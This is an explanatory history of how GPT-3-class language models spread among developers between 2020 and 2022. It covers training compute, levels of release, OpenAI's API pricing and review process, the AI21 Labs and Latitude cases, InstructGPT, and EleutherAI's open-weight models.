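# How large language models spread among developers, 2020–2022

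## GPT-3-class models and the ways they spread

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how probable each possible next word in a passage is. It writes by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the passage. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any earlier one of the same basic design. Over the next two and a half years, companies and research groups in North America, Europe and Asia built models on a similar scale. Some kept their models private, some sold access over the internet, and a few put the finished files online for anyone to copy. Researchers call this spread diffusion, which also covers the spread of training code, datasets and know-how.

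A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, software runs the model over a huge collection of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. The final values, called weights, are stored in an ordinary computer file. Anyone who has that file can run the model, copy it or train it further without the developer's help. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill about 350 gigabytes. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the period, had at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so even someone with the file would have needed several such chips to run the model.

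*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 billion words. About 60 per cent came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from books, English Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The team sampled more heavily from sources it considered better, so training went through Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

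### What GPT-3 could do from a few examples

Earlier language models mostly needed further training for each task. A developer who wanted a translator collected thousands of labelled examples and used them to adjust the model's weights, which is called fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the task into the prompt, the text the model continues. A prompt might contain a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one last English sentence. The most likely continuation is a French translation of that sentence. The team called this few-shot learning and usually supplied 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once.

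The best evidence that the examples in the prompt mattered comes from a puzzle unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The researchers put a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked for the word back. GPT-3 got about 8 per cent right with an instruction alone, 45 per cent with one example and 67 per cent with a hundred. Given examples, it also solved every two-digit addition in the test, 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text got only half of the two-digit additions right. Memorisation explains little of this, because a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test.

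GPT-3 was a fluent writer. When told that the invented verb "screeg" means to swing a sword at something, it wrote a plausible sentence about people doing so. In another experiment, Brown and colleagues asked about 80 Americans per model to judge whether a person or a machine had written short news articles. Participants were right 52 per cent of the time with GPT-3, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and 86 per cent of the time with a deliberately bad model.

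GPT-3's results were uneven. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word. On Natural Questions, a test of detailed factual knowledge, it scored 29.9 per cent, while a fine-tuned model one-sixteenth its size scored 36.6 per cent. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, though the team found that this made little difference to most scores.

### Counting the computation

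Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one such operation. A simple rule for estimating it comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for every token, a multiplication and an addition. Training then needs a backward pass, a calculation of how changing each parameter would have changed the error, and this costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six:

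C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10^23 using a more precise count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to complete the training computation.

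The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the ones before it. The omission hardly matters at GPT-3's size, where attention adds less than 2 per cent to the total under Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) and *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) still use the shortcut. It is useful for a history of diffusion because it lets an outsider estimate the compute used to train a model from two numbers that developers often published.

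Compute also helps predict how good a model is likely to be. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss fell along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grew. With plenty of data, it was proportional to N^-0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5 per cent. This gain was small but dependable, which gave OpenAI reason to expect that a far larger model would be better. The trend with compute then held for another two orders of magnitude, up to GPT-3, with small deviations.

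### Which models count

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), Ben Cottier's set of case studies of nine models for Rethink Priorities, defines a GPT-3-class model ("GPT-3-like" in Cottier's wording) as a dense model trained to predict text token by token, using at least 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of GPT-3's total. In a dense model, every parameter is used to process every token. The definition excludes sparse models, which send each token through only some of their parts and so can have an enormous number of parameters while doing only modest computation per token.

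Developers advertised parameter counts, which can mislead even among dense models because they don't reflect how long a model was trained. Brown and colleagues compared a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with RoBERTa-Large, an older model with 355 million parameters. The GPT-3 version was more than seven times larger, but the two took nearly the same compute to train because RoBERTa-Large was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the GPT-3 version on only 300 billion. A model with GPT-3's full 175 billion parameters would fall short of Cottier's threshold of 10^23 FLOP if its developer stopped training before about 95 billion tokens, while a model with 60 billion parameters would exceed it after 300 billion.

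Compute is still only a proxy for ability. A team can waste it on poor data or a badly run training job, and a later team with better methods can get the same performance with less. But the threshold separates GPT-3 from the smaller 13-billion-parameter version, which struggled with two-digit sums and took less than a quarter of 10^23 FLOP to train.

### Routes to a model

A developer that wants a GPT-3-class model can wait for open publication, in which a model's owner publicly releases the weights. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so anyone who wanted to hold such a model had to find another way.

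Cottier counts a new model as a replication of an existing one if it is trained from random parameters, has an identical architecture, and performs within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. Cottier acknowledges that the 2 per cent figure is somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta had described its own model, OPT-175B, as comparable to GPT-3. OPT-175B was about 2 per cent worse than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests, so it only just qualifies, and a slightly stricter cut-off would leave no successful replication of GPT-3 in Cottier's study.

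Most developers took the published method, made a modest change, such as to the size or training recipe, and produced a comparable or better model rather than trying to copy GPT-3. Cottier calls this incremental research and counts nine GPT-3-class models developed this way before OPT-175B. It takes much the same skills as replication, so the developers of these models could also have copied GPT-3 had they wanted to.

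Two developers may also reach the same result independently. Secrecy does little to delay a rival that is about to make the same discovery. Cottier doubts that independent discovery contributed much to the spread of GPT-3-class models.

Cottier set aside theft and leaks because they did not seem to have been relevant so far. That is reasonable for a study of public evidence, although a successful theft might never become public. Leaks did happen elsewhere in the field. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep weights on secured servers, but insights about training methods also exist in documents and people's heads and can be revealed in conversation,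 as RAND, the American research organisation, points out.

### Levels of access

There are several options between keeping a model secret and making it public. Solaiman arranges them in six levels and places each system by how its developer first released it.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer chooses to publish, if anything | Gopher (DeepMind) |
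| Gradual or staged | Use parts of the system as the developer releases them over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Type into the developer's website or app and read the output | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the weights themselves, but without every other component, such as the training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
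| Fully open | Obtain all the components, including weights, code and training data | BLOOM (the BigScience research collaboration) |

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. When a company offers its model through an API, the weights stay on the company's servers, so it can monitor and limit customers' use or cut them off. The company can still reveal more about the model than it intends. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, built a testing tool that helped to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models OpenAI was offering through its API.

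Developers lose most of that control when users can download a model, because users can strip out content filters and developers have no good way of tracking them. A developer can keep some control by gating the download, which means supplying the weights only to applicants it approves, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Solaiman considers gating a real but unreliable barrier, since approved researchers can pass the file on. Open weights, by contrast, are weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence says about their use. A model with open weights is still not fully open if the developer holds back the training data.

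### GPT-2, the precedent

Solaiman says the move towards more restricted releases began with GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Solaiman co-wrote OpenAI's own account of that release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI announced GPT-2 in four sizes in February 2019 but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November.

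OpenAI said it released the sizes one at a time because it worried that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abusive posts on social media. The delays gave its staff months to see what people did with a smaller model before deciding about the next, and gave the public some time to get used to convincing machine-written text. Meanwhile, four research partners could study the larger models under contract. They could not use the model commercially or pass it on, and they had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it.

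OpenAI also watched public forums where it expected misuse to start. Its staff found people discussing misuse but very little sign of anyone carrying it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues concede that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

By then students were already building their own versions of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, replicated the model and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published a similar model in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the full weights, partly to show that it was feasible. OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far such efforts had progressed. In its report, it accepted that secrecy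 was no longer a workable strategy for GPT-2, because "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release".

How far that lesson applied to GPT-3 depended on how much compute it took to replicate the model. Brown and colleagues used about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was close to GPT-2 in size, and about 130 times as much to train GPT-3.

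## GPT-3 and the sale of access through an API

Brown and colleagues' paper of May 2020 described GPT-3's design, training method and test scores, but outsiders had no way to try the model. On 11 June, OpenAI began offering access through its first commercial product, an API that took in a passage of text and returned a continuation. The API was in private beta, and developers had to apply to join. OpenAI (2020) named Reddit, the search company Algolia and the Middlebury Institute, an American graduate school, among the first users. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, also mentions the legal software company Casetext and Latitude, a small games company in Utah.

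Customers did not need to know any machine learning, which was much of the appeal. They could steer the model with a few examples in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues had done, or fine-tune a version on OpenAI's servers by supplying a set of examples. By September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access.

Nine months after the API launched, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). At that rate, it took about seven weeks to produce as many words as OpenAI had used to train it. Viable used it to summarise customer feedback, Fable Studio to write dialogue for a virtual character, and Algolia to answer questions from news archives. Many of the developers had no background in AI or software engineering, so the use of GPT-3 was spreading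 much faster than the ability to build such a model.

### Reviewing the uses

OpenAI let approved developers experiment fairly freely but reviewed every application before it went live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how risky the application was and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was, because a spammer could use a tool that writes any amount of text on any subject, whereas a tool that only summarises support tickets can do little harm. OpenAI suggested ways to narrow an application, such as limiting the length of the output, restricting the topics or having a person check the text before anyone else saw it.

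By March 2021 developers had to put in safeguards of this kind before launch. OpenAI also offered a filter that labelled text safe, sensitive or unsafe. It had set the filter to be cautious, so a lot of harmless text was flagged. The company said it would cut off customers whose applications caused harm through harassment, deception, radicalisation or spam, or who did too little to stop their users from misusing the model.

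Academics could apply through a separate programme. It too had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020, but OpenAI was admitting very few and giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

### Prices

The beta was free until 1 October 2020. Synced (2020) reported that Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, posted the first price list on Reddit about a month before it took effect. The first 100,000 tokens were free. After that, $100 a month bought 2 million tokens and $400 bought 10 million, or 5 cents and 4 cents per 1,000 tokens (roughly 700 words). The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API and it ain't cheap* reported that customers on the $100 plan paid 8 cents for each extra 1,000 tokens. The largest customers negotiated their own terms.

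OpenAI later charged by the token, with a separate rate for each of four models. It cut all four rates on 1 September 2022, as OpenAI told developers on its forum:

| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens before the cut | Price from 1 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Davinci (the largest) | $0.06 | $0.02 |
| Curie | $0.006 | $0.002 |
| Babbage | $0.0012 | $0.0005 |
| Ada | $0.0008 | $0.0004 |

Customers paid for the tokens they sent as well as those they received, so a prompt that filled GPT-3's 2,048-token window with examples cost about 12 cents per request at the old Davinci rate. That was trivial for an experiment but a serious expense for a product with many users.

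Competition may have helped to bring the price down. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* points to several new models that anyone could download, among them BLOOM, which Eteria was offering to host for $0.04 per 1,000 tokens. That was a third less than OpenAI's old price but twice its new one. The timing alone doesn't show that competition caused the cut, because OpenAI could also have found cheaper ways to run its models.

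### Three reasons for an API

When OpenAI launched the API, it gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The largest models were so difficult and expensive to run that hardly anyone except larger companies could have used the weights, whereas small businesses could use an API. And OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which it could not do once people had copies of the model.

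The second reason is a good reason to offer an API, since just holding GPT-3 in memory took several of the best chips then available. But OpenAI could have offered an API and also published the weights, which would have helped universities and large companies with the hardware without hurting small businesses. Only the other two reasons explain why OpenAI withheld the weights. A rival hosting company with a copy of GPT-3 could have undercut OpenAI's prices, and OpenAI could not have recalled the weights after publishing them.

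OpenAI's later account fits this reading. In a submission to the US government about open weights, OpenAI (2024) quoted its original statements about the GPT-3 decision on revenue and misuse, but not the one about the difficulty of running the model. The submission also described how control over access had let OpenAI, working with Microsoft, find and cut off state-linked hackers who were using its later models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines without OpenAI knowing.

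OpenAI's leaders said in 2020 that money mattered. Chief executive Sam Altman quoted Walt Disney to Vanian: "We don't make movies to make money, we make money to make more movies."

### What "exclusive" meant

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI announced the same day that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services, but did not use the word "exclusively". It promised that API customers would notice no difference.

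After giving Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI continued to sell access to the model through its API, but only Microsoft had access to the underlying code, which allowed it to build the model into its products, adapt it and modify it, as MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020) explained. The licence prevented other companies, such as a competing cloud provider, from licensing their own copy. It did not stop anyone from training a similar model using the published paper.

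Microsoft became a second seller of the same models in November 2021, when it introduced the Azure OpenAI Service. Companies could use GPT-3 with the security and privacy arrangements of Microsoft's cloud, but at first only by invitation, according to Microsoft's *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*. Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models in 2026, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

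The licence drew criticism because OpenAI had started as a non-profit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. MIT Technology Review complained that OpenAI was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies, when only the wealthiest firms could afford the computing that advanced AI required. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the news site GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was more forgiving because he thought OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories, and that GPT-3 was a scaled-up version of existing technology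 anyway.

The critics were right that the deal concentrated control of GPT-3. Afterward, only OpenAI and Microsoft could alter the model, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, including the cloud that ran the API. But Domingos's point that GPT-3 was mostly a matter of scale also held up. It implied that anyone with enough money and engineers could build a similar model, and AI21 Labs did so within a year.

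### Renting compared with holding

API customers could build a business on GPT-3, but they could not examine the model's internals, run it on their own machines, or keep using a version after OpenAI changed it. OpenAI said at the launch that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, which was convenient for most customers but made it harder for researchers to repeat experiments.

Users of the API could not be sure which model they were using, because OpenAI's documentation gave the models' names but not their sizes. To compare their own models with GPT-3, staff at AI21 Labs had to run tests through the API and match the scores to those in Brown and colleagues' paper. They concluded that Davinci was the 175-billion-parameter model and Curie the 6.7-billion-parameter one.

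### The end of the waitlist

OpenAI dropped the waiting list on 18 November 2021, so developers in "supported countries" could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). The announcement did not name the excluded countries or give a reason for excluding them. Developers there had to find another supplier or model.

OpenAI attributed the change to progress with its safeguards, including the free content filter and the Instruct Series models, which followed instructions better. At the same time, it published a list of banned content covering hate, harassment, the glorification of violence, encouragement of self-harm, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It also banned adult content, saying that its systems could not yet reliably tell acceptable material from harmful material, but that it might allow some later.

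Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) notes that developers still needed OpenAI's approval to launch a full-scale product. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, told Axios that the misuse the company had found so far was "really, really low". This is weak evidence that the model was safe to release more widely, because OpenAI had screened the users in advance and could count only the misuse it noticed. OpenAI did learn from watching them, however, that misuse of the API often took different forms from those it had feared most, as it wrote in *Language model safety and misuse*.

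### AI21 Labs and other sellers

By then OpenAI had a direct competitor. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company founded in 2017, launched two Jurassic-1 language models in August 2021 and sold access to them through its own API. The larger one, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training it on 300 billion tokens took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, almost the same as GPT-3.

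This was incremental research in Cottier's sense. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues say in the white paper *Jurassic-1* that they took their training settings from Brown and colleagues and tried to imitate part of GPT-3's mix of training data. They made two main changes to the design.

The first change was to the model's shape. Language models like GPT-3 process text through a stack of layers, each of which represents a token as a long list of numbers. A theoretical paper had suggested that GPT-3 had too many layers for its size and would have done better with about 80 layers and longer lists. AI21 used 76 layers where GPT-3 had 96, and lists of 13,824 numbers where GPT-3's had 12,288. Layers run in sequence, but a chip can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, so a model with fewer layers and longer lists runs faster. On the same hardware, AI21's design generated text up to 23 per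 cent faster than GPT-3's, though it sped up each training step by only 1.5 per cent.

AI21's second change was to the vocabulary, the list of tokens the model can read and write. GPT-3's vocabulary had about 50,000 entries, all of them words or pieces of words. AI21's had about 256,000 and included whole phrases, such as "National Public Radio". The same English text took 28 per cent fewer tokens with AI21's vocabulary, which reduced the computation needed and left room for more examples in a prompt. OpenAI's and AI21's prices per token are therefore not directly comparable.

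Jumbo was about as good as GPT-3. On ten tests without examples in the prompt, both models averaged 66.7 per cent. Lieber and colleagues found that trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "Q:" instead of "Question:", could move a score by a point or two, so small differences on individual tests mean little. Jumbo was better at predicting text from 16 of 19 collections, and its lead was especially large on computer code and mathematics. Lieber and colleagues also suggest that Jumbo could beat GPT-3 when given many examples, since more of them fit into its prompt, but they report that experiment only for their smaller model.

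*New GPT-3 competitor* (2021), a forum post from the same month, found it notable that AI21 had gone so little beyond GPT-3. Based on earlier trends, its author had expected a successor to have at least ten times as many parameters. But even a near-copy was significant for the spread of the technology, because it showed that a company much less prominent than OpenAI could match GPT-3 using published methods and confirm the match using OpenAI's own API.

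AI21 also let anyone sign up and start using Jumbo immediately, as AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* advertised, and users could train a custom version with as few as 50 to 100 examples. VentureBeat's *Stuck in GPT-3's waitlist* presented this as an alternative for developers still waiting for access from OpenAI. OpenAI ended its own waitlist three months later. It never said that AI21 had influenced the decision, but a waitlist protects much less once developers can use a comparable model without one.

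AI21 was less forthcoming about safety. According to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, the company declined to say what it had done to reduce bias and toxic output, or whether it would let outsiders audit the models before launch. The white paper includes one bias test, on which the Jurassic-1 models did marginally better than GPT-3, but Lieber and colleagues warn against giving the result much weight.

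Other companies also began selling access to their models through an API. Cohere, in Toronto, had founders from Google's AI research group, including a co-author of the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3. It offered models that write text and models better suited to searching and sorting it, and customers could fine-tune them, as a Cohere employee explains in *Applying massive language models in the real world with Cohere*. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, Germany, sold access to its Luminous models in the same way. None of these companies published the weights of the models it was selling, so customers had more suppliers to choose from but still could not get their own copies of the models.

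### AI Dungeon, a customer's experience

AI Dungeon is an adventure game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 using GPT-2, and 100,000 people played it that month, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Because GPT-2's weights were public, Latitude did not need OpenAI's permission to run the game.

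In July 2020, Latitude added a version based on GPT-3 to its game AI Dungeon. Latitude named the model Dragon and had fine-tuned it on its own game data after several weeks of work with OpenAI. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) reported that players paid $10 a month for it. Players noticed at once that the stories were much more coherent. But Latitude was now renting the model, its most important component, from a single supplier, OpenAI.

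By OpenAI's own criteria, AI Dungeon was a risky application because it let the public generate long passages about almost anything. OpenAI promoted it anyway, and did not make Latitude, the game's developer, use the filters it required of most customers. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, found that marketers were using the game to write promotional copy. This in effect let them use GPT-3 without going through OpenAI's review.

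The arrangement broke down in the spring of 2021, when it emerged that some players were generating sexual stories about children. Accounts differ on who raised the problem. OpenAI told Wired that its new monitoring system had found the material in April and that it had asked Latitude to act immediately. In *OpenAI and Filters*, written about two years later, Latitude says that it learned early in 2021 that players were publishing such stories and that it started the discussions with OpenAI. Both may be true, since Latitude describes published stories and OpenAI describes what players were typing in private. The accounts agree that OpenAI then set the terms. Latitude says that it had to either adopt OpenAI's filters, which would have blocked even fantasy violence, or quickly build its own, and that it thought OpenAI might shut the game down.

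Latitude built its own filter and switched on a first version on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. It worked badly. One player complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger a warning. An automatic system banned some people who had done nothing wrong, and players were furious to learn that staff would read private stories the filter had flagged. Players weren't always to blame for the offending text. Members of the game's community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and Latitude says OpenAI's underlying model contained some as well.

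In a second incident, Latitude learned on 27 May 2021 that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from AI Dungeon stories on the message board 4chan. OpenAI had been sending game text to a data-labelling company to help detect sexual content involving children, and a contractor working for a subcontractor had leaked the excerpts. Latitude says in *Taskup Data Incident* that OpenAI had shared the text without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that OpenAI had to approve Latitude's public statements at the time, which delayed its warning to players. These are Latitude's claims alone, made after it had fallen out with OpenAI, but they describe risks that any API customer takes on and that someone running the model privately can avoid.

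Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* describes a compromise the companies reached in August. When a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude would send the request to one of its own models instead of blocking it. The player got a slower response but could keep playing.

By the end of 2021, Latitude had replaced OpenAI with AI21 Labs as its main supplier. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022) gives two reasons, OpenAI's content restrictions and the cost. AI21 was advertising its own service, but other evidence supports both reasons. Latitude complained about the filters in its own account, and Walton gave figures for the cost in Newsio's *ChatGPT and generative AI are booming, but the costs can be extraordinary* (2023). At the peak in 2021, Latitude was spending nearly $200,000 a month on OpenAI's models and Amazon's cloud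 servers. Covering that would have taken nearly 20,000 subscribers at $10 a month, and the game's entire daily audience was only a little over 20,000, according to OpenAI's website.

Latitude began with Jurassic-1 Jumbo and then moved to a 17-billion-parameter model from AI21. Its tests suggested that the smaller model was good enough for the game, and the model was also cheaper and faster. Latitude spent some of the savings on generating several responses at a time and showing the player the best. For its free players, Latitude used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with open weights from EleutherAI, as it explains in *What is Griffin?*.

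Latitude's break with OpenAI was temporary. By February 2024 players could choose from several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and some with open weights, according to Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates*. Latitude no longer depended on any one supplier, which was possible only because others had built models good enough to replace GPT-3.

### Principles from three competitors

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*, a short set of principles for companies that provide language models. The three companies said that providers should ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, and enforce the ban with measures such as rate limits, filters, monitoring and approval before launch. They also recommended that providers test their models thoroughly, document known weaknesses, try to reduce harmful output and share what they learn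 about misuse. Finally, they said that providers should treat reviewers of model output decently and hold outside contractors to clear standards.

The companies called the principles preliminary and expected them to change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expressed support for them in *What development of LLM best practices means for the enterprise*. The principles set no deadlines, named no one to check compliance and carried no penalty for ignoring them, so they mostly recorded what API sellers were already doing or had said they would do.

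The three companies hoped that the principles would be useful "regardless of release strategy", including for developers who published their models. The advice on testing and documentation was useful to those developers, but rate limits, monitoring and approval before launch work only when the model runs on the provider's own servers. The companies did not discuss whether developers should publish weights, although Meta had begun supplying OPT-175B to approved researchers a month earlier.

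### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

While other developers were catching up with GPT-3, OpenAI was changing what it sold. GPT-3 continued text rather than following instructions. If someone asked it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests, since such lists are common on the web. Customers worked around this by including carefully written examples in their prompts.

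In January 2022 OpenAI made a new family of models, InstructGPT, the default in its API. It had hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of requests, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions to train the fine-tuned GPT-3 to give such answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

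The instruction-following models made OpenAI's product harder to copy. A laboratory that reproduced GPT-3 exactly would now have a model noticeably worse to use than the one OpenAI was selling. The extra training took less than 2 per cent as much computing power as GPT-3 had, but it required human judgements and realistic requests to collect them on. The API gave OpenAI an advantage in obtaining these requests, most of which came from people trying out earlier versions of the instruction-following models on its website. Cottier's threshold counts only training compute, so it does not reflect this difference.

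OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on the same approach, on 30 November 2022. Anyone in a supported country could use it for free on a web page, without writing a program or designing a prompt. OpenAI again kept the weights private. In March 2023 it began selling access to ChatGPT's model through the API for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens. This was a tenth of the price of its best GPT-3 model, as Willison notes in *OpenAI*, and one-thirtieth of what Davinci had cost in August 2022.

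## EleutherAI: a volunteer attempt to reproduce GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, while companies were selling access to their models, a group of volunteers set out to build one that anyone could download. One of the volunteers, Connor Leahy, had earlier replicated GPT-2. Leahy posted a message about training a much larger model on Discord, a chat service popular with video-game players, and another user replied "this but unironically", according to EleutherAI (2021). In July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 and publish the result. They called it LibreAI, but soon renamed it EleutherAI after the Greek word for liberty.

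Anyone could join, and almost all work happened in public channels. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI* that most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Some joined because they couldn't get access to GPT-3. Shivanshu Purohit, who later worked on the group's largest model, was still waiting for access to OpenAI's API when he heard about the project.

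### Building the Pile

The volunteers first needed text to train on. OpenAI had named the sources of GPT-3's training data but had not released the data. Members looked at raw pages from Common Crawl, found them appalling, and decided to collect something better, which took months of scraping and cleaning. Laurence Golding, a web developer who had found the server through a Reddit post, spent a month on the work. The group called the resulting dataset the Pile and put a paper about it online on 1 January 2021.

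The Pile contains 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources. Besides web pages, books and Wikipedia, it includes medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles, chat logs and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Like OpenAI, the group repeated the sources it considered best. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a narrower range of text, so a model trained on the Pile could not be an exact copy. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) consider the training data the largest unknown when comparing their model with GPT-3.

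CoreWeave, which later supplied the group's chips, says no public dataset of similar size and quality existed before the Pile. Other developers soon used it, including AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1.

### Google's free chips

Leahy still had access to TPUs, Google's own AI chips, from the GPT-2 project. Google lent them for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, but the supply was limited and Google could take them back at any time. In an early FAQ, EleutherAI said it planned to get more by asking for them.

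Google asked participants to publish their work and report back on how the chips performed. It also gained public examples of large models trained on its hardware, along with the code for training them.

The volunteers had to use Google's machine-learning software, TensorFlow, with an obscure extension for splitting a model across many chips. They found both badly documented but managed to train two models, called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They saw the models as practice for something much bigger, left them in storage for months, and were surprised by the interest when they released them. By July 2021 people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

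GPT-J followed in June. Ben Wang wrote simpler training code using JAX, a newer Google library, and the group used it to train the 6-billion-parameter model on spare TPUs. GPT-J performed about as well as Curie, the second-largest model in OpenAI's API. A year after OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3, anyone could download a rough equivalent of one of its smaller versions.

| Model | Release of weights | Parameters | Training hardware | Licence |
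|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion | Google TPUs | MIT |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google TPUs | Apache 2.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | 96 Nvidia A100s | Apache 2.0 |

Both licences let people use, alter and sell the models. None of the three came with anything like OpenAI's review of applications.

### The deal with CoreWeave

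The group calculated that training a model the size of GPT-3 on Google's chips would take at least two years, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. Then CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics chips (GPUs) for rendering computer-generated images, approached the group with an offer.

Stella Biderman, who managed the project, announced the terms of a deal with CoreWeave on 2 January 2021. CoreWeave would provide enough GPUs to train a GPT-3-scale model, and neither side would pay the other. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to produce a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights. Biderman told members that CoreWeave was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had announced its exclusive licence to GPT-3 just over three months earlier.

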